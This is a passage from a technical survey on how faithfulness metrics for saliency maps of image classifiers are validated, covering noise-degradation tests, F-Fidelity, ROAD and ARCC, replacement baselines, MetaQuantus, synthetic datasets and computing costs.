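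The trend tests also have weaknesses. Correlation ignores the size of a change. If the probability of the attacker's label rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1, a map that covers 1%, 2% and then 3% of the trigger gets a perfect score, although it misses nearly all of the trigger. The third test is easy to pass because late checkpoints have similar weights, and any method that depends on the weights will produce similar maps for them. The tests can also give opposite results for the same method. In He and colleagues' ResNet-18 examples, the gradient scores 0.98 with the evolving backdoor and −0.88 with the partial trigger.

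µF and the backdoor benchmark also favour different methods. On Fel and Vigouroux's CIFAR-10 networks, Grad-CAM had a much higher µF than the gradient. On backdoored networks for the same dataset, Yang and colleagues found that the gradient did better than Grad-CAM. The networks differ, and so do the areas that matter to them, so this doesn't prove that µF is wrong. Computing µF on the backdoored networks would show whether it prefers the maps that find the trigger, but neither study did this.

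Common metrics do better when the images are synthetic. In *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses synthetic images with known correct attributions, the insertion and deletion scores agreed with those attributions. So did Sensitivity-N, which is closely related to µF but repeats the calculation for subsets of different sizes.

MeGe and ReCo would probably miss a planted background, though none of these studies tested either metric. If all the dogs stand in front of bamboo, five networks trained on different parts of the data will all learn to identify dogs by the bamboo. Their explanation maps will agree and MeGe will be high, because the shortcut works throughout the dataset.

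*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) supports Fel and Vigouroux's view that faithfulness is separate from the quality of a network's reasons. It compares several ways of training networks to rely on the object instead of a shortcut. One method made the networks more robust to changes in the shortcut and more reliant on the object, but it lowered the faithfulness score of their explanations.

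## Damaging the explanation and leaving the classifier intact

Selbæk and Hammer tested metrics on tabular data by damaging the explanations and leaving the model unchanged. The same design works for images. If the original map is reasonably faithful, adding noise makes it less faithful, and a good metric should give the noisy version a worse score.

### Six versions of one map

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025) tested metrics this way. They computed maps with Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad-Squared for images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, then added random noise in proportions of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100%. This gave six versions of each map in a known order of quality.

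They measured how well a metric recovered the order by computing Spearman's rank correlation between the noise level and the score. If higher scores mean better explanations, the ideal correlation is −1, because the score should fall as the noise increases. Suppose a metric gives the six versions, from least to most noisy, scores of 0.40, 0.35, 0.36, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.15. The second and third versions are in the wrong order, so the correlation is −0.94.

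The scores also depend on how many pixels count as highlighted, so Zheng and colleagues used 19 sizes, from the top 5% of pixels to the top 95%. For the macro correlation, they ranked the versions by the area under the curve of score against size. For the micro correlation, they ranked the versions at each size and averaged the results.

### Getting the classifier used to missing pixels

The simplest metric in their comparison, which they call Fidelity, turns the highlighted pixels black and counts how often the classifier loses the correct answer:

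$$\mathrm{Fid}^{+}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\mathbb{1}[f(x_i^{-})=y_i]\Big)$$

Here $x_i^{-}$ is image $i$ without its highlighted pixels, $y_i$ is its label, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Higher scores are better. A second version, Fid⁻, keeps the highlighted pixels and removes the rest, so lower scores are better.

The ResNet that Zheng and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 classified 73% of intact test images correctly. Blackening a random 5% of the pixels lowered its accuracy to 57%, and blackening 10% lowered it to 42%, so even a meaningless map can get a high Fid⁺.

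An older remedy is ROAR (remove and retrain), which trains a new network on images with the highlighted pixels removed and then measures its accuracy. The new network learns to handle the missing pixels, but the shape of the removed area can reveal the label. If a map traces a bicycle exactly, the network can learn to recognise a bicycle-shaped hole. ROAR also requires training a new network for every explanation method.

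F-Fidelity fine-tunes one copy of the classifier on images with up to 10% of their pixels removed at random. The choice of pixels doesn't depend on any explanation, so the shape of the removed area contains no information about the label. After fine-tuning, the CIFAR-100 network was still 73% accurate with 10% of the pixels missing.

To score a map, the software removes a random part of the highlighted area. With $s$ highlighted pixels in an image of $d$ pixels, it removes

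$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta d)$$

pixels, where $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1 by default. A CIFAR-100 image has 1,024 pixels. If the map highlights 102 of them, the software removes 51. If it highlights 512, half would be 256, but the software stops at 102 because the network has not learned to cope with larger gaps. It draws 50 such samples per image and averages the results.

### Which metrics recovered the order

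The table shows the macro correlations for Fid⁺, where −1 is perfect. R-Fidelity is an earlier metric that also removes a random part of the highlighted area, but without the fine-tuning or the 10% limit. ViT is a small vision transformer.

| Maps | Network and dataset | Fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
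| SmoothGrad-Squared | ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | ViT, CIFAR-100 | −0.94 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | ViT, Tiny ImageNet | −0.82 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| LayerCAM | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.26 | −0.26 |

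F-Fidelity is never worse than the others, but R-Fidelity matches it in five of the seven rows, so limited random removal is enough in most cases. Fine-tuning makes a difference only in the last two rows, and F-Fidelity's results there are still weak. With six versions, about 12% of random orderings would reach a correlation of −0.60 or better, and about a third would reach −0.26 or better.

Plain Fidelity and ROAR rank the maps in these two rows in almost the reverse of the correct order, with the noisiest maps scoring best. For Fidelity, this is probably because a clean Grad-CAM map blacks out one solid blob, while a noisy one blacks out the same number of pixels scattered across the image, which this ResNet handles badly. For ROAR, the shape of the removed blob may reveal the class, and noise destroys that shape.

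With Fid⁻, all four metrics recovered the order perfectly in all seven rows, even though plain Fidelity then gives the network mostly black images. Unfamiliar images therefore do not always spoil a ranking. They do the most harm when removing the region highlighted by the better map leaves the less disruptive hole.

Zheng and colleagues found that the problem was much smaller with text. Removing 10% of the words lowered one sentiment classifier's accuracy only from 82% to 80%, and plain Fidelity ranked the noisy explanations almost perfectly. They recommend first measuring accuracy under random masking, then using a simple metric if accuracy hardly falls.

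### What adding noise leaves untested

The known order depends on the original map being good, because adding noise to a map that is no better than random doesn't make it worse. Noise is also only one kind of error. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients produce maps with different textures, and a metric that detects noise in either one may still be biased when used to compare the two.

Selbæk and Hammer avoid removal in their own metric. It adds up the effects that an explanation assigns to the feature values and measures how well the sum reproduces the model's predictions on unseen data. The method is hard to apply to photographs because a pixel position, unlike a table column such as age, doesn't mean the same thing in every example.

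Another problem with F-Fidelity is that it scores a map of the original classifier using the responses of a fine-tuned copy. Fine-tuning lowered the CIFAR-100 transformer's accuracy on intact images from 50% to 47%, and training with larger masks made the copy agree less with the original. Zheng and colleagues compared a few Grad-CAM maps from both networks by eye and found them similar, which is limited evidence that the networks use the same pixels.

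This matters even more for a damaged classifier, because fine-tuning uses the training labels and lasts 100 epochs, so it would probably repair weights damaged with noise. The metric would then score the maps against a repaired network. Fine-tuning the copy to reproduce the damaged classifier's predictions might avoid this. For networks trained on wrong labels or planted backgrounds, the fine-tuning data would need to contain the same faults.

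### Diagnosticity

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, introduced a simpler measure for text classifiers. The diagnosticity of a metric $F$ is the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v \mid u\succ v)$$

where $u \succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that the metric ranks them in this order. In the example with six noisy maps, there are 15 pairs and the metric gets one wrong, so its diagnosticity is 14/15, or 0.93.

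Since nobody can be certain which of two explanations is more faithful, Chan and colleagues pair the output of a real method, such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, with random scores for the same sentence. They prove that if the real method's explanation is the more faithful one in each pair with a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the estimate is off by less than $\varepsilon$. They assume that $\varepsilon$ is small because a real method at least uses the model, unlike random scores.

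They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two networks. The averages over the datasets, in percent, were:

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness: fall in probability when the top words are removed | 76.7 | 75.5 |
| Sufficiency: fall in probability when only the top words remain | 73.6 | 75.1 |
| Monotonicity: correlation of importance with probability as words are added | 73.3 | 74.9 |
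| Correlation of importance with probability as words are removed | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Share of words to remove before the label changes | 67.6 | 64.0 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1 | 10.5 |

Random guessing would score 50%, so even the best metric here gets only halfway from chance to a perfect score. The 8% in the last row is so low because removing one word rarely changes the label, so most pairs tie, and a tie counts as a failure. It doesn't mean that the metric tends to score random explanations higher.

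Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, also used random maps as a control, but with images. They tested ResNet-50, VGG, AlexNet and a vision transformer. Deleting pixels often failed to separate real maps from random ones on all four networks. Replacing pixels with the average colour failed on the three convolutional networks, and blurring failed on AlexNet. All three replacements ranked SmoothGrad first on the convolutional networks. Cohen and colleagues suspect it ranks first because it highlights scattered pixels, which would also explain the reversed rankings on CIFAR-100.

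Their alternative uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint the highlighted area as the classifier's second-choice class. The map gets credit only if the prediction changes to that class. This separated real maps from random ones better, and its rankings agreed more with people's preferences. But agreement with people, like a good localisation score, is weak evidence of faithfulness. The second choice may also be close to arbitrary when the classifier is badly damaged.

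### Maps that win without explaining anything

A metric should also reject useless maps that are not random. Besides the map of all ones, which gets a perfect average drop, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* describes a map of all zeros, which gets the best complexity score because it highlights nothing. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a similar case, Fake-CAM, in which a deliberately wrong map outperforms leading methods on existing metrics.

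ADCC was meant to prevent such wins by taking the harmonic mean of three scores:

$$\mathrm{ADCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{average drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

Coherency is the correlation between an image's explanation map and a second map, which is computed from the image multiplied by the first map. A map of all ones and a map of all zeros now each fail on one component.

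*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* shows that ADCC can give a high score to an uninformative map. Its example, HalfCAM, is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1. Multiplying an image by this map only dims it, so the classifier can often still recognise the object. If the average drop is 0.1, complexity is 0.5 and coherency is 1 (because HalfCAM always returns the same map), ADCC is 0.73.

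The paper proposes ARCC, which replaces the average drop term with ROAD. ROAD removes 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the least important and once starting with the most important, and fills the gaps by blending in the surrounding colours. The score is the average difference in the classifier's confidence between the two orders. HalfCAM gives nearly all pixels the same value, so the order of removal is arbitrary and the difference should be close to zero. With a ROAD of 0.02, the harmonic mean in the example falls from 0.73 to 0.06.

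In tests with four networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, ROAD and ARCC gave low scores to all three trivial maps, while average drop and ADCC gave HalfCAM scores comparable to those of real methods. The paper also tested the metrics on synthetic images of coloured shapes on crowded backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* books. Each kind of shape appears on the same range of backgrounds, so the background can't reveal the label. ARCC correlated best with how closely the maps matched the shape's true position, and average drop correlated worst. On FunnyBirds, another synthetic dataset, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

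The networks classified the shapes with about 99% accuracy, which supports treating the shape as the correct explanation. However, a network might identify a triangle from just one corner.

### How the replacement changes the ranking

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the baseline used to replace removed pixels can decide which explanation method ranks highest. The study compared more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 kinds of baseline, including black, noise, average colours and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking on the deletion metric changed greatly from one baseline to another.

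They prove that this happens even for a linear model, $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$. Take one pixel with brightness 0.9 and weight 1, and another with brightness 0.1 and weight 3. Turning the first black lowers the score by 0.9 and turning the second black lowers it by only 0.3, so a good map should rank the first pixel higher, as gradient × input does. If the replacement instead darkens each pixel by 0.1, the score falls by 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so the second pixel should rank higher, as it does in the plain gradient map. Both maps describe the model correctly, but gradient × input measures the effect of turning each pixel black, while the plain gradient measures the effect of changing each pixel by the same amount.

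Rankings by insertion were more stable, but this may mostly reflect how quickly each method gets the network back to images like its training data. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and adds the most important pixels first. Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, as measured by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation.

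They also found a trade-off, because replacements that removed more information produced stranger images. Generating a new background doesn't solve this if the network uses the background. For example, if a network recognises huskies by the snow, an image generator may fill the removed snow with more snow. The proposed alternative is a synthetic image, optimised for each network so that the output of the layer before the class scores is close to zero.

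In a degradation test, a replacement image that carries no information for the intact network may carry some for the damaged one, but making a new image for each network changes the metric along with the classifier. A fixed black image doesn't solve this either, because the damaged network may respond to black differently. Fel and Vigouroux computed µF only with zeros, so it is unknown whether their flat curves would stay flat with other replacements.

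### Removed patches and the choice of class in breast scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compares replacements on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes. Some of the areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better, were:

| Map | Far below the normal range ("black") | Far above it ("white") | Lowest intensity in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
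| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Attention masking stops the transformer from using a patch at all, so it needs no replacement value. Convolutional networks have no direct equivalent.

The top two methods swap places, but their confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that the ranking changed. The gap between the methods and the random map changes much more clearly. Grad-CAM beats the random map by only 0.008 with black patches and by 0.176 with attention masking, while HiResCAM is slightly worse than random with black patches. Using the lowest intensity in each scan separated Grad-CAM from random almost as well as attention masking did, so the study's conclusion that fixed intensities leave the methods close to random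 holds for black but not for the lowest intensity.

Under attention masking, averaging the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes raised the deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random map's score. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore comes from explaining the same class that the metric evaluates.

In a degradation test, damage often changes the predicted class, so the experimenter has to choose whether to explain the original prediction, the new one or the correct label. MetaQuantus keeps the original prediction, while Fel and Vigouroux explain whatever each network predicts. These two rules could give different results for the same network and damage.

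### Choosing settings to pick a winner

Someone who knows that settings matter can use them to favour a method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tried this with 18 combinations of common settings. They varied the number of pixels removed per step, the replacement (two kinds of noise or blur) and whether to normalise the map. On MNIST, changing only the replacement from uniform noise to blur changed the winner:

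| Method | Deletion area, uniform noise | Deletion area, blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

On a set of small chest X-rays, they could get any of the three methods to rank first. On ImageNet, the gradient ranked first in all their attempts, though its lead was as small as 0.5 points out of 75.

They also tuned the settings separately for each method, which cut the score for LRP on MNIST from 25.20 to 7.86. At least part of this drop may come from how the area is calculated. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so removing 28 at a time takes 28 steps and removing 56 takes 14. The published areas seem to grow with the number of steps, in which case larger steps would lower the score even if the curve had the same shape. Dividing by the number of steps would remove this effect. In a degradation test, any such change in settings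 between the intact and damaged networks could easily affect the score more than the damage does.

Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank, which averages each method's rank over all reasonable settings. On ImageNet this puts the gradient last, although it came first with the standard settings and every time settings were chosen to favour another method. Averaging makes the ranking harder to manipulate, but it gives a poor replacement as much weight as a good one, and someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable.

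### Training on damaged images

If metrics are unreliable largely because the network is unfamiliar with the images they use, training it on such images should make them more reliable. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, tested this with ResNet-50s on five datasets, 12 explanation methods and eight metrics. They added images with masked or blurred regions to the training data, then used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistent the ranking of the methods was across test images.

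Alpha rose by an average of 0.06. Adding both small adversarial changes to the images and a loss function that reduces overconfidence increased the gain to 0.08, but the adversarial changes alone slightly lowered alpha. Individual results varied widely. On a dataset of cars, with masked images and the new loss function, alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for a metric that hides the highlighted area but fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for average drop, which hides everything else.

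Training on masked images raised accuracy on masked test images of cars from 56% to 70% and barely changed accuracy on unmasked ones. This suggests that unfamiliar images cause some of the disagreement, though higher agreement doesn't make a metric valid. Gomez and Mouchère based the masks on a rough saliency map from the network's last feature maps, so the training may favour explanation methods that use those maps. F-Fidelity avoids this problem by using random masks.

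For networks trained on wrong labels or planted faults, an experimenter could add random masks to the training images from the start, at every level of damage. All the networks would then have been trained on some images with missing pixels and would not need later fine-tuning.

An easier precaution is to repeat the random control that the Quantus guidelines recommend at every level of damage. Suppose that removing the highlighted pixels lowers the class score by 0.50 on both the intact and the damaged network, while removing random pixels lowers it by 0.10 on the intact network and 0.45 on the damaged one. From the deletion result alone, the map appears equally faithful to both networks, but its advantage over random removal shrinks from 0.40 to 0.05.

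## The datasets and classifiers behind the tests

The outcome of a degradation test also depends on the images and the network that the experimenter starts with. Fel and colleagues tested MeGe and ReCo on the first four datasets below, and Hedström and colleagues ran MetaQuantus on the last four:

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Images | Network | Undamaged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
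| ImageNet subset | 224 × 224 | 50 | about 65,000 | ResNet-50 | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 60,000 | ResNet-18 | 78% |
| EuroSAT | 64 × 64 | 10 | 27,000 | ResNet-18 | 95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 70,000 | ResNet-18 | 92% |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 | 1,000 | 206 | ResNet-18 | about 70% |
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 1,024 | LeNet | 98% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 1,024 | LeNet | 87% |
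| Digits pasted on CIFAR-10 photographs | 32 × 32 | 10 | 384 | ResNet-9 | 98% |

The image counts for MetaQuantus cover the test images it scored. MeGe and ReCo can use a whole dataset because each of the five networks leaves out a different fifth of it. Fel and colleagues don't report an image count for their ImageNet subset, so that entry is an estimate based on ImageNet's roughly 1,300 training images per class. Hedström and colleagues don't report their ImageNet network's accuracy, so that entry is an estimate based on the published ResNet-18 weights, which usually reach about 70%.

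The ResNet-18s are smaller than standard, with 26 to 46 filters in the first layer instead of the usual 64. This may partly explain the 78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where a standard ResNet-18 can exceed 90%.

### Blank borders and large objects

Multiplying a map by the image makes any two maps agree on a black background, and a short calculation shows how much this matters. For gradient × input, Fel and colleagues multiply each pixel value by the absolute gradient. No attribution is negative, so the blank pixels all tie for last place. If a share $b$ of the pixels is blank and two maps rank the other pixels in completely unrelated orders, their rank correlation is still about

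$$\rho=\frac{3b}{3b+(1-b)^2}$$

If two networks' explanations agree about nothing outside the blank pixels, their similarity would still be 0.86 when half the image is blank, and 0.98 in MNIST, where about 80% of pixels are blank. The MNIST explanations would then be only 0.02 apart, which leaves damage almost no room to lower MeGe. Comparing only the pixels that aren't black would solve the problem.

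Blank borders also affect faithfulness scores. Fel and colleagues replace removed pixels with black, which leaves a black border unchanged. MetaQuantus replaces them with random values from the range of the test set, which scatters grey specks across the border. The same map of the same digit can therefore get a different µF in the two experiments.

Object size matters more for localisation metrics. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the box around the object covers 59% of the image on average. A randomly chosen pixel would land inside the box, and so pass the pointing game, 59% of the time, so a map that damage has made meaningless still scores about 0.59. Many scores are also close to the maximum. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on one transformer with only 51% of its attribution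 inside the object's exact outline, so its maps could get considerably worse before the score changed.

Hedström and colleagues chose their four datasets because they include the bounding boxes that localisation metrics need. In MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the boxes cover about 35% of the image on average, but some cover up to 64%.

### Too few disagreements for ReCo

ReCo requires pairs of networks in which exactly one classifies the image correctly. Networks usually classify their own training images almost perfectly, so most of these pairs arise when the network that did not train on an image misclassifies it. This happens for about 13,200 of the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, where accuracy is 78%, but only about 1,350 of the 27,000 in EuroSAT, where accuracy is 95%. Each such image gives up to four distances, but they are not independent evidence because they all use the same map from the network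 that was wrong.

MNIST would be even worse. At 98% accuracy, about 1,300 of its 70,000 images would account for nearly all the disagreements, and many of those are probably badly written digits. ReCo would then measure how the networks handle odd cases.

A low starting accuracy gives ReCo more images with disagreements to use, but the results may not apply to the accurate networks used in practice. If the CIFAR-10 networks had been 95% accurate, they would have produced about 3,000 such images instead of 13,200.

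### What five networks per condition cost

The ImageNet subset requires the most computation of the four datasets for MeGe and ReCo, because its images have 49 times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10. Fel and colleagues use five networks for each of seven conditions, but they need to train only 20, for the undamaged condition and the three with wrong labels. For the other three conditions, they add weight noise to networks they have already trained.

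The paper gives no training times, so the cost has to be estimated from some assumptions. Suppose that each network goes through its 52,000 training images 90 times, that a training step takes as much computation as three ordinary passes through the network, and that one graphics processor handles 2,500 passes per second. Explaining all 65,000 images with all 35 networks takes 2.3 million maps per explanation method. The totals are:

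| Step | Passes through the network | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| Training 20 networks | 281 million | 31 hours |
| Grad-CAM maps | 7 million | 46 minutes |
| Integrated Gradients maps, 60 steps each | 410 million | 46 hours |
| RISE maps, 4,000 masks each | 9.1 billion | 42 days |

Retraining therefore adds computing time, but with RISE it is a small part of the total. Occlusion could be even slower than RISE. Nishankar and colleagues measured an average of 11 seconds per occlusion map, and at that rate 2.3 million maps would take about 290 days.

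Explaining a sample of 2,000 images instead of 65,000 would cut the time for the RISE maps to a little over a day. However, at 88% accuracy, only about 240 of those images would produce disagreements for ReCo, and a EuroSAT sample of the same size would produce only about 100.

Sampling doesn't reduce training time. Training the 20 networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about 26 days under the same assumptions. MetaQuantus avoids this training because it needs only one trained network, which the experimenter can download.

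### Synthetic images with a known cause

Natural photographs don't come with a list of what the network should have used. Several synthetic datasets try to supply one.

FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced in 2023, contains computer-drawn birds of 50 invented species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and the software can redraw a bird with any one of these parts left out. An experimenter can therefore measure how much the beak affects a network's output without blanking out part of the image. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so the redrawn birds resemble images the network was trained on.

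In CLEVR-XAI (2022), Arras, Osman and Samek pair pictures of simple solid shapes with questions, such as "What colour is the small sphere?" A mask marks the objects that the answer depends on. The mask for a picture changes with the question, so a map that always highlights every object will score badly. Relevance mass accuracy, one of the localisation metrics in MetaQuantus, comes from this work.

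The BAM dataset (Yang and Kim, 2019) consists of scene photographs with objects pasted onto them. One network learns to classify the object and another the scene. Every object appears on every kind of scene, so neither predicts the other, unlike in the birds-and-dogs images. A good explanation method should assign the object more attribution for the first network than for the second.

With any artificial images, a network may rely on something other than the features the dataset marks as relevant. In FunnyBirds, experimenters can remove a bird's beak to check whether the network ignores it. A CLEVR-XAI mask shows which object matters to the question, but not whether the network used the object's edge, colour or shadow.

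FunnyBirds would suit a graded degradation test. An experimenter could draw a growing share of the training birds without beaks, measure how much less each network relies on beaks, and check whether the metrics give higher scores to maps that show the same decline. But computer-drawn birds lack the clutter and texture of photographs. A study by He and colleagues found that standard faithfulness tests worked on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10, so success on simple pictures may not carry over to photographs.

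### Satellite images

Klotz and colleagues ran MetaQuantus on three satellite datasets, using ResNets and 512 images per dataset. The images differ from ordinary photographs in two ways that matter for metrics. They have no background, because every pixel belongs to some kind of land, and a single kind can fill the whole frame. Some also have up to ten bands, including near-infrared, in which zero hardly ever occurs, so black is an even stranger replacement value than it is in a photograph.

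Three metrics have the same definition in this study and in the original one. Their meta-consistency, averaged over the weight and input tests, was:

| Metric | MNIST | ImageNet | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Sparseness | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Entropy | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Sparseness does slightly better than the local Lipschitz estimate on ImageNet but much worse on satellite images. The studies used different numbers of explanation methods, but this changes the chance level by only about 0.04. A metric that looks reliable on one kind of image can therefore be mediocre on another.

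The two localisation metrics scored 0.51 and 0.52, barely above the 0.50 a constant metric would score. If forest fills the image, every pixel counts as correct, so the score stays at its maximum whatever the map shows.

Faithfulness metrics had a related problem, because a network can still recognise farmland after some of it has been removed from the picture. IROF, which removes whole segments in order of importance, was most reliable (0.75) when it removed the least important segments first and filled them with the average colour. Removing the most important segments first lowered its reliability to 0.64 with the average colour, 0.61 with black and 0.58 with random values.

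With ten-band images, only 1% of the IROF scores got worse under strong noise, although the score reaction was a perfect 1.0. A score reaction of 1.0 means a clear shift, so the two numbers together imply that the scores mostly improved when they should have fallen. Klotz and colleagues suggest instead that the scores hardly changed, which is inconsistent with that score reaction.

The study also shows that a reliable metric isn't necessarily valid. Average sensitivity, which measures how much a map changes on average when noise is added to the image, had the joint second-highest meta-consistency (0.68), but on two of the three datasets it ranked random maps above all five real explanation methods.

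### Other architectures and kinds of data

Nishankar and colleagues applied their 13 methods to a ResNet-50 and seven transformers or hybrid networks, all undamaged. Every average µF was between −0.07 and 0.09, while Fel and colleagues had reported 0.47 to 0.67 for three of the same methods on their ImageNet ResNet-50s. Different settings probably explain most of this gap. Fel and colleagues removed 15% of the image at a time, while Nishankar and colleagues removed only 224 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.4%, which may barely change a network's output.

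They also used only 20 subsets per image. The µF scores of individual images had standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25, close to the standard deviation of about 0.23 for the correlation between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers. With these settings, a flat µF curve under damage would be uninformative, because the score is already near zero for an intact network.

The pointing game's rankings of explanation methods correlated only weakly between networks, with an average rank correlation of 0.35 across pairs. The correlation was 0.17 between the ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer that replaces standard attention with a linear form that needs less computation. Grad-CAM's score fell from 0.98 on the ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, which is below chance. A degradation test that relies on Grad-CAM to produce good maps of the intact network could therefore fail on EfficientViT even before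 the network is degraded.

A larger comparison from 2024, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* by Klein, Lüth and colleagues, had more encouraging results. It scored 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics on photographs, satellite images and eye scans, and on 3D medical scans and point clouds (objects stored as sets of points in space). Rankings usually carried over between datasets and architectures of the same kind, but not from images to 3D data.

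The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Klein and colleagues tested only one transformer on images, a standard one, and left out localisation metrics. They also make an exception for Grad-CAM and related methods, whose rankings changed more between architectures. Their result therefore provides little evidence about newer transformers such as EfficientViT.

They also measured how much metrics for the same property disagree. For each explanation method, they computed the standard deviation of the ranks that 11 faithfulness metrics gave it. The average was 3.35 on ResNet-50, 3.31 on another convolutional network and 3.45 on the transformer, so the disagreement hardly depends on the architecture. It is also large, since ranking the 14 methods available for a convolutional network at random would give a standard deviation of about 4.0.

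Complexity metrics seem to work less well on large images than on small ones. Klein and colleagues note that the three they used were first demonstrated on small images and treat each pixel separately. On larger images, a smooth Grad-CAM blob scores as more complex than a scatter of isolated pixels because it covers thousands of pixels.

Neither comparison damaged the networks, which leaves large gaps. Fel and colleagues tested MeGe, ReCo and µF under graded damage only on ResNets. MetaQuantus included two vision transformers, but only with localisation and complexity metrics. None of these studies tested metrics under damage on hybrid or linear-attention networks, 3D scans or point clouds. Experiments with planted marks and half-trained networks have used X-rays, but they did not compute µF, MeGe or ReCo.

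Some of these gaps could be filled without training any new models. The eight networks that Nishankar and colleagues used are publicly available, so anyone could add increasing amounts of noise to the weights and compute µF at each level.

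## Should a faithfulness score fall when the classifier gets worse?

If someone ran that experiment and µF stayed level as the noise increased, researchers would disagree about whether the metric had passed. Fel and colleagues would say it had, because they expect a faithfulness score to stay level when a classifier gets worse. But in MetaQuantus, Hedström and colleagues count it against a metric if its score does not get worse once noise has changed the prediction.

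### Faithful maps of bad classifiers

The argument for a flat score is that faithfulness relates a map to one particular network, whatever that network has learned. Fel and colleagues note that an explanation method could have high fidelity even for a random network. A linear classifier shows how. Its class score is

$$f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$$

and gradient × input, with the signs kept, gives pixel $i$ the attribution $w_i x_i$. Setting any group of pixels to zero lowers the score by exactly the sum of their attributions, so µF is 1. This is true of random weights as well as trained ones, so accuracy could fall from 95% to chance without changing µF.

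There is no such guarantee for deep networks. An explanation method may produce less faithful maps for a damaged network, and µF should then fall. A flat curve also means little if it starts low. The gradient has a µF of only 0.23 on the undamaged CIFAR-10 networks. If it stayed there under damage, the maps would have been poor all along.

Fel and colleagues also describe µF as independent of the quality of the explanations, where "quality" means generality and consistency. They conclude that faithfulness alone isn't enough, because a faithful map can show reasons that apply to only a few images or that contradict another network's. The flat curve supports that conclusion, provided µF measures faithfulness.

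### The reasoning behind MetaQuantus

Hedström and colleagues assume that an ideal metric would score each undamaged explanation close to the best its method can achieve. Strong noise destroys the information the explanation depends on, so the score should get worse. They considered checking instead whether the ranking of the methods changes, but it would stay the same if all the methods got worse by the same amount.

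This reasoning assumes that a map of a noisy network is a worse explanation. But the software computes a new map from the noisy network and scores it against that same network, and in the linear example the new map is exactly right. A metric that gave perfect scores before and after the noise would get 1 for both kinds of stability and 0 for both kinds of reaction. Its average would be 0.50, the same as for the useless metric that returns a constant.

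MetaQuantus also explains the originally predicted class after adding the noise. The maps from before and after the noise therefore explain the same class, but if the noise changes the prediction, the second map doesn't explain the damaged network's decision.

Keeping the original class can also change the score for purely arithmetical reasons. Suppose the metric uses probabilities, and the intact network predicted "cat" but the damaged one gives "cat" a probability of only 0.01. Removing pixels can then lower the score by at most 0.01, however well the map identifies the evidence for "cat". In a network with ten classes, the predicted class always has a probability of at least 0.10. Fel and colleagues explain each network's own prediction, so removing pixels can lower their scores by more. Scoring the same networks both ways would show how much the choice of class matters.

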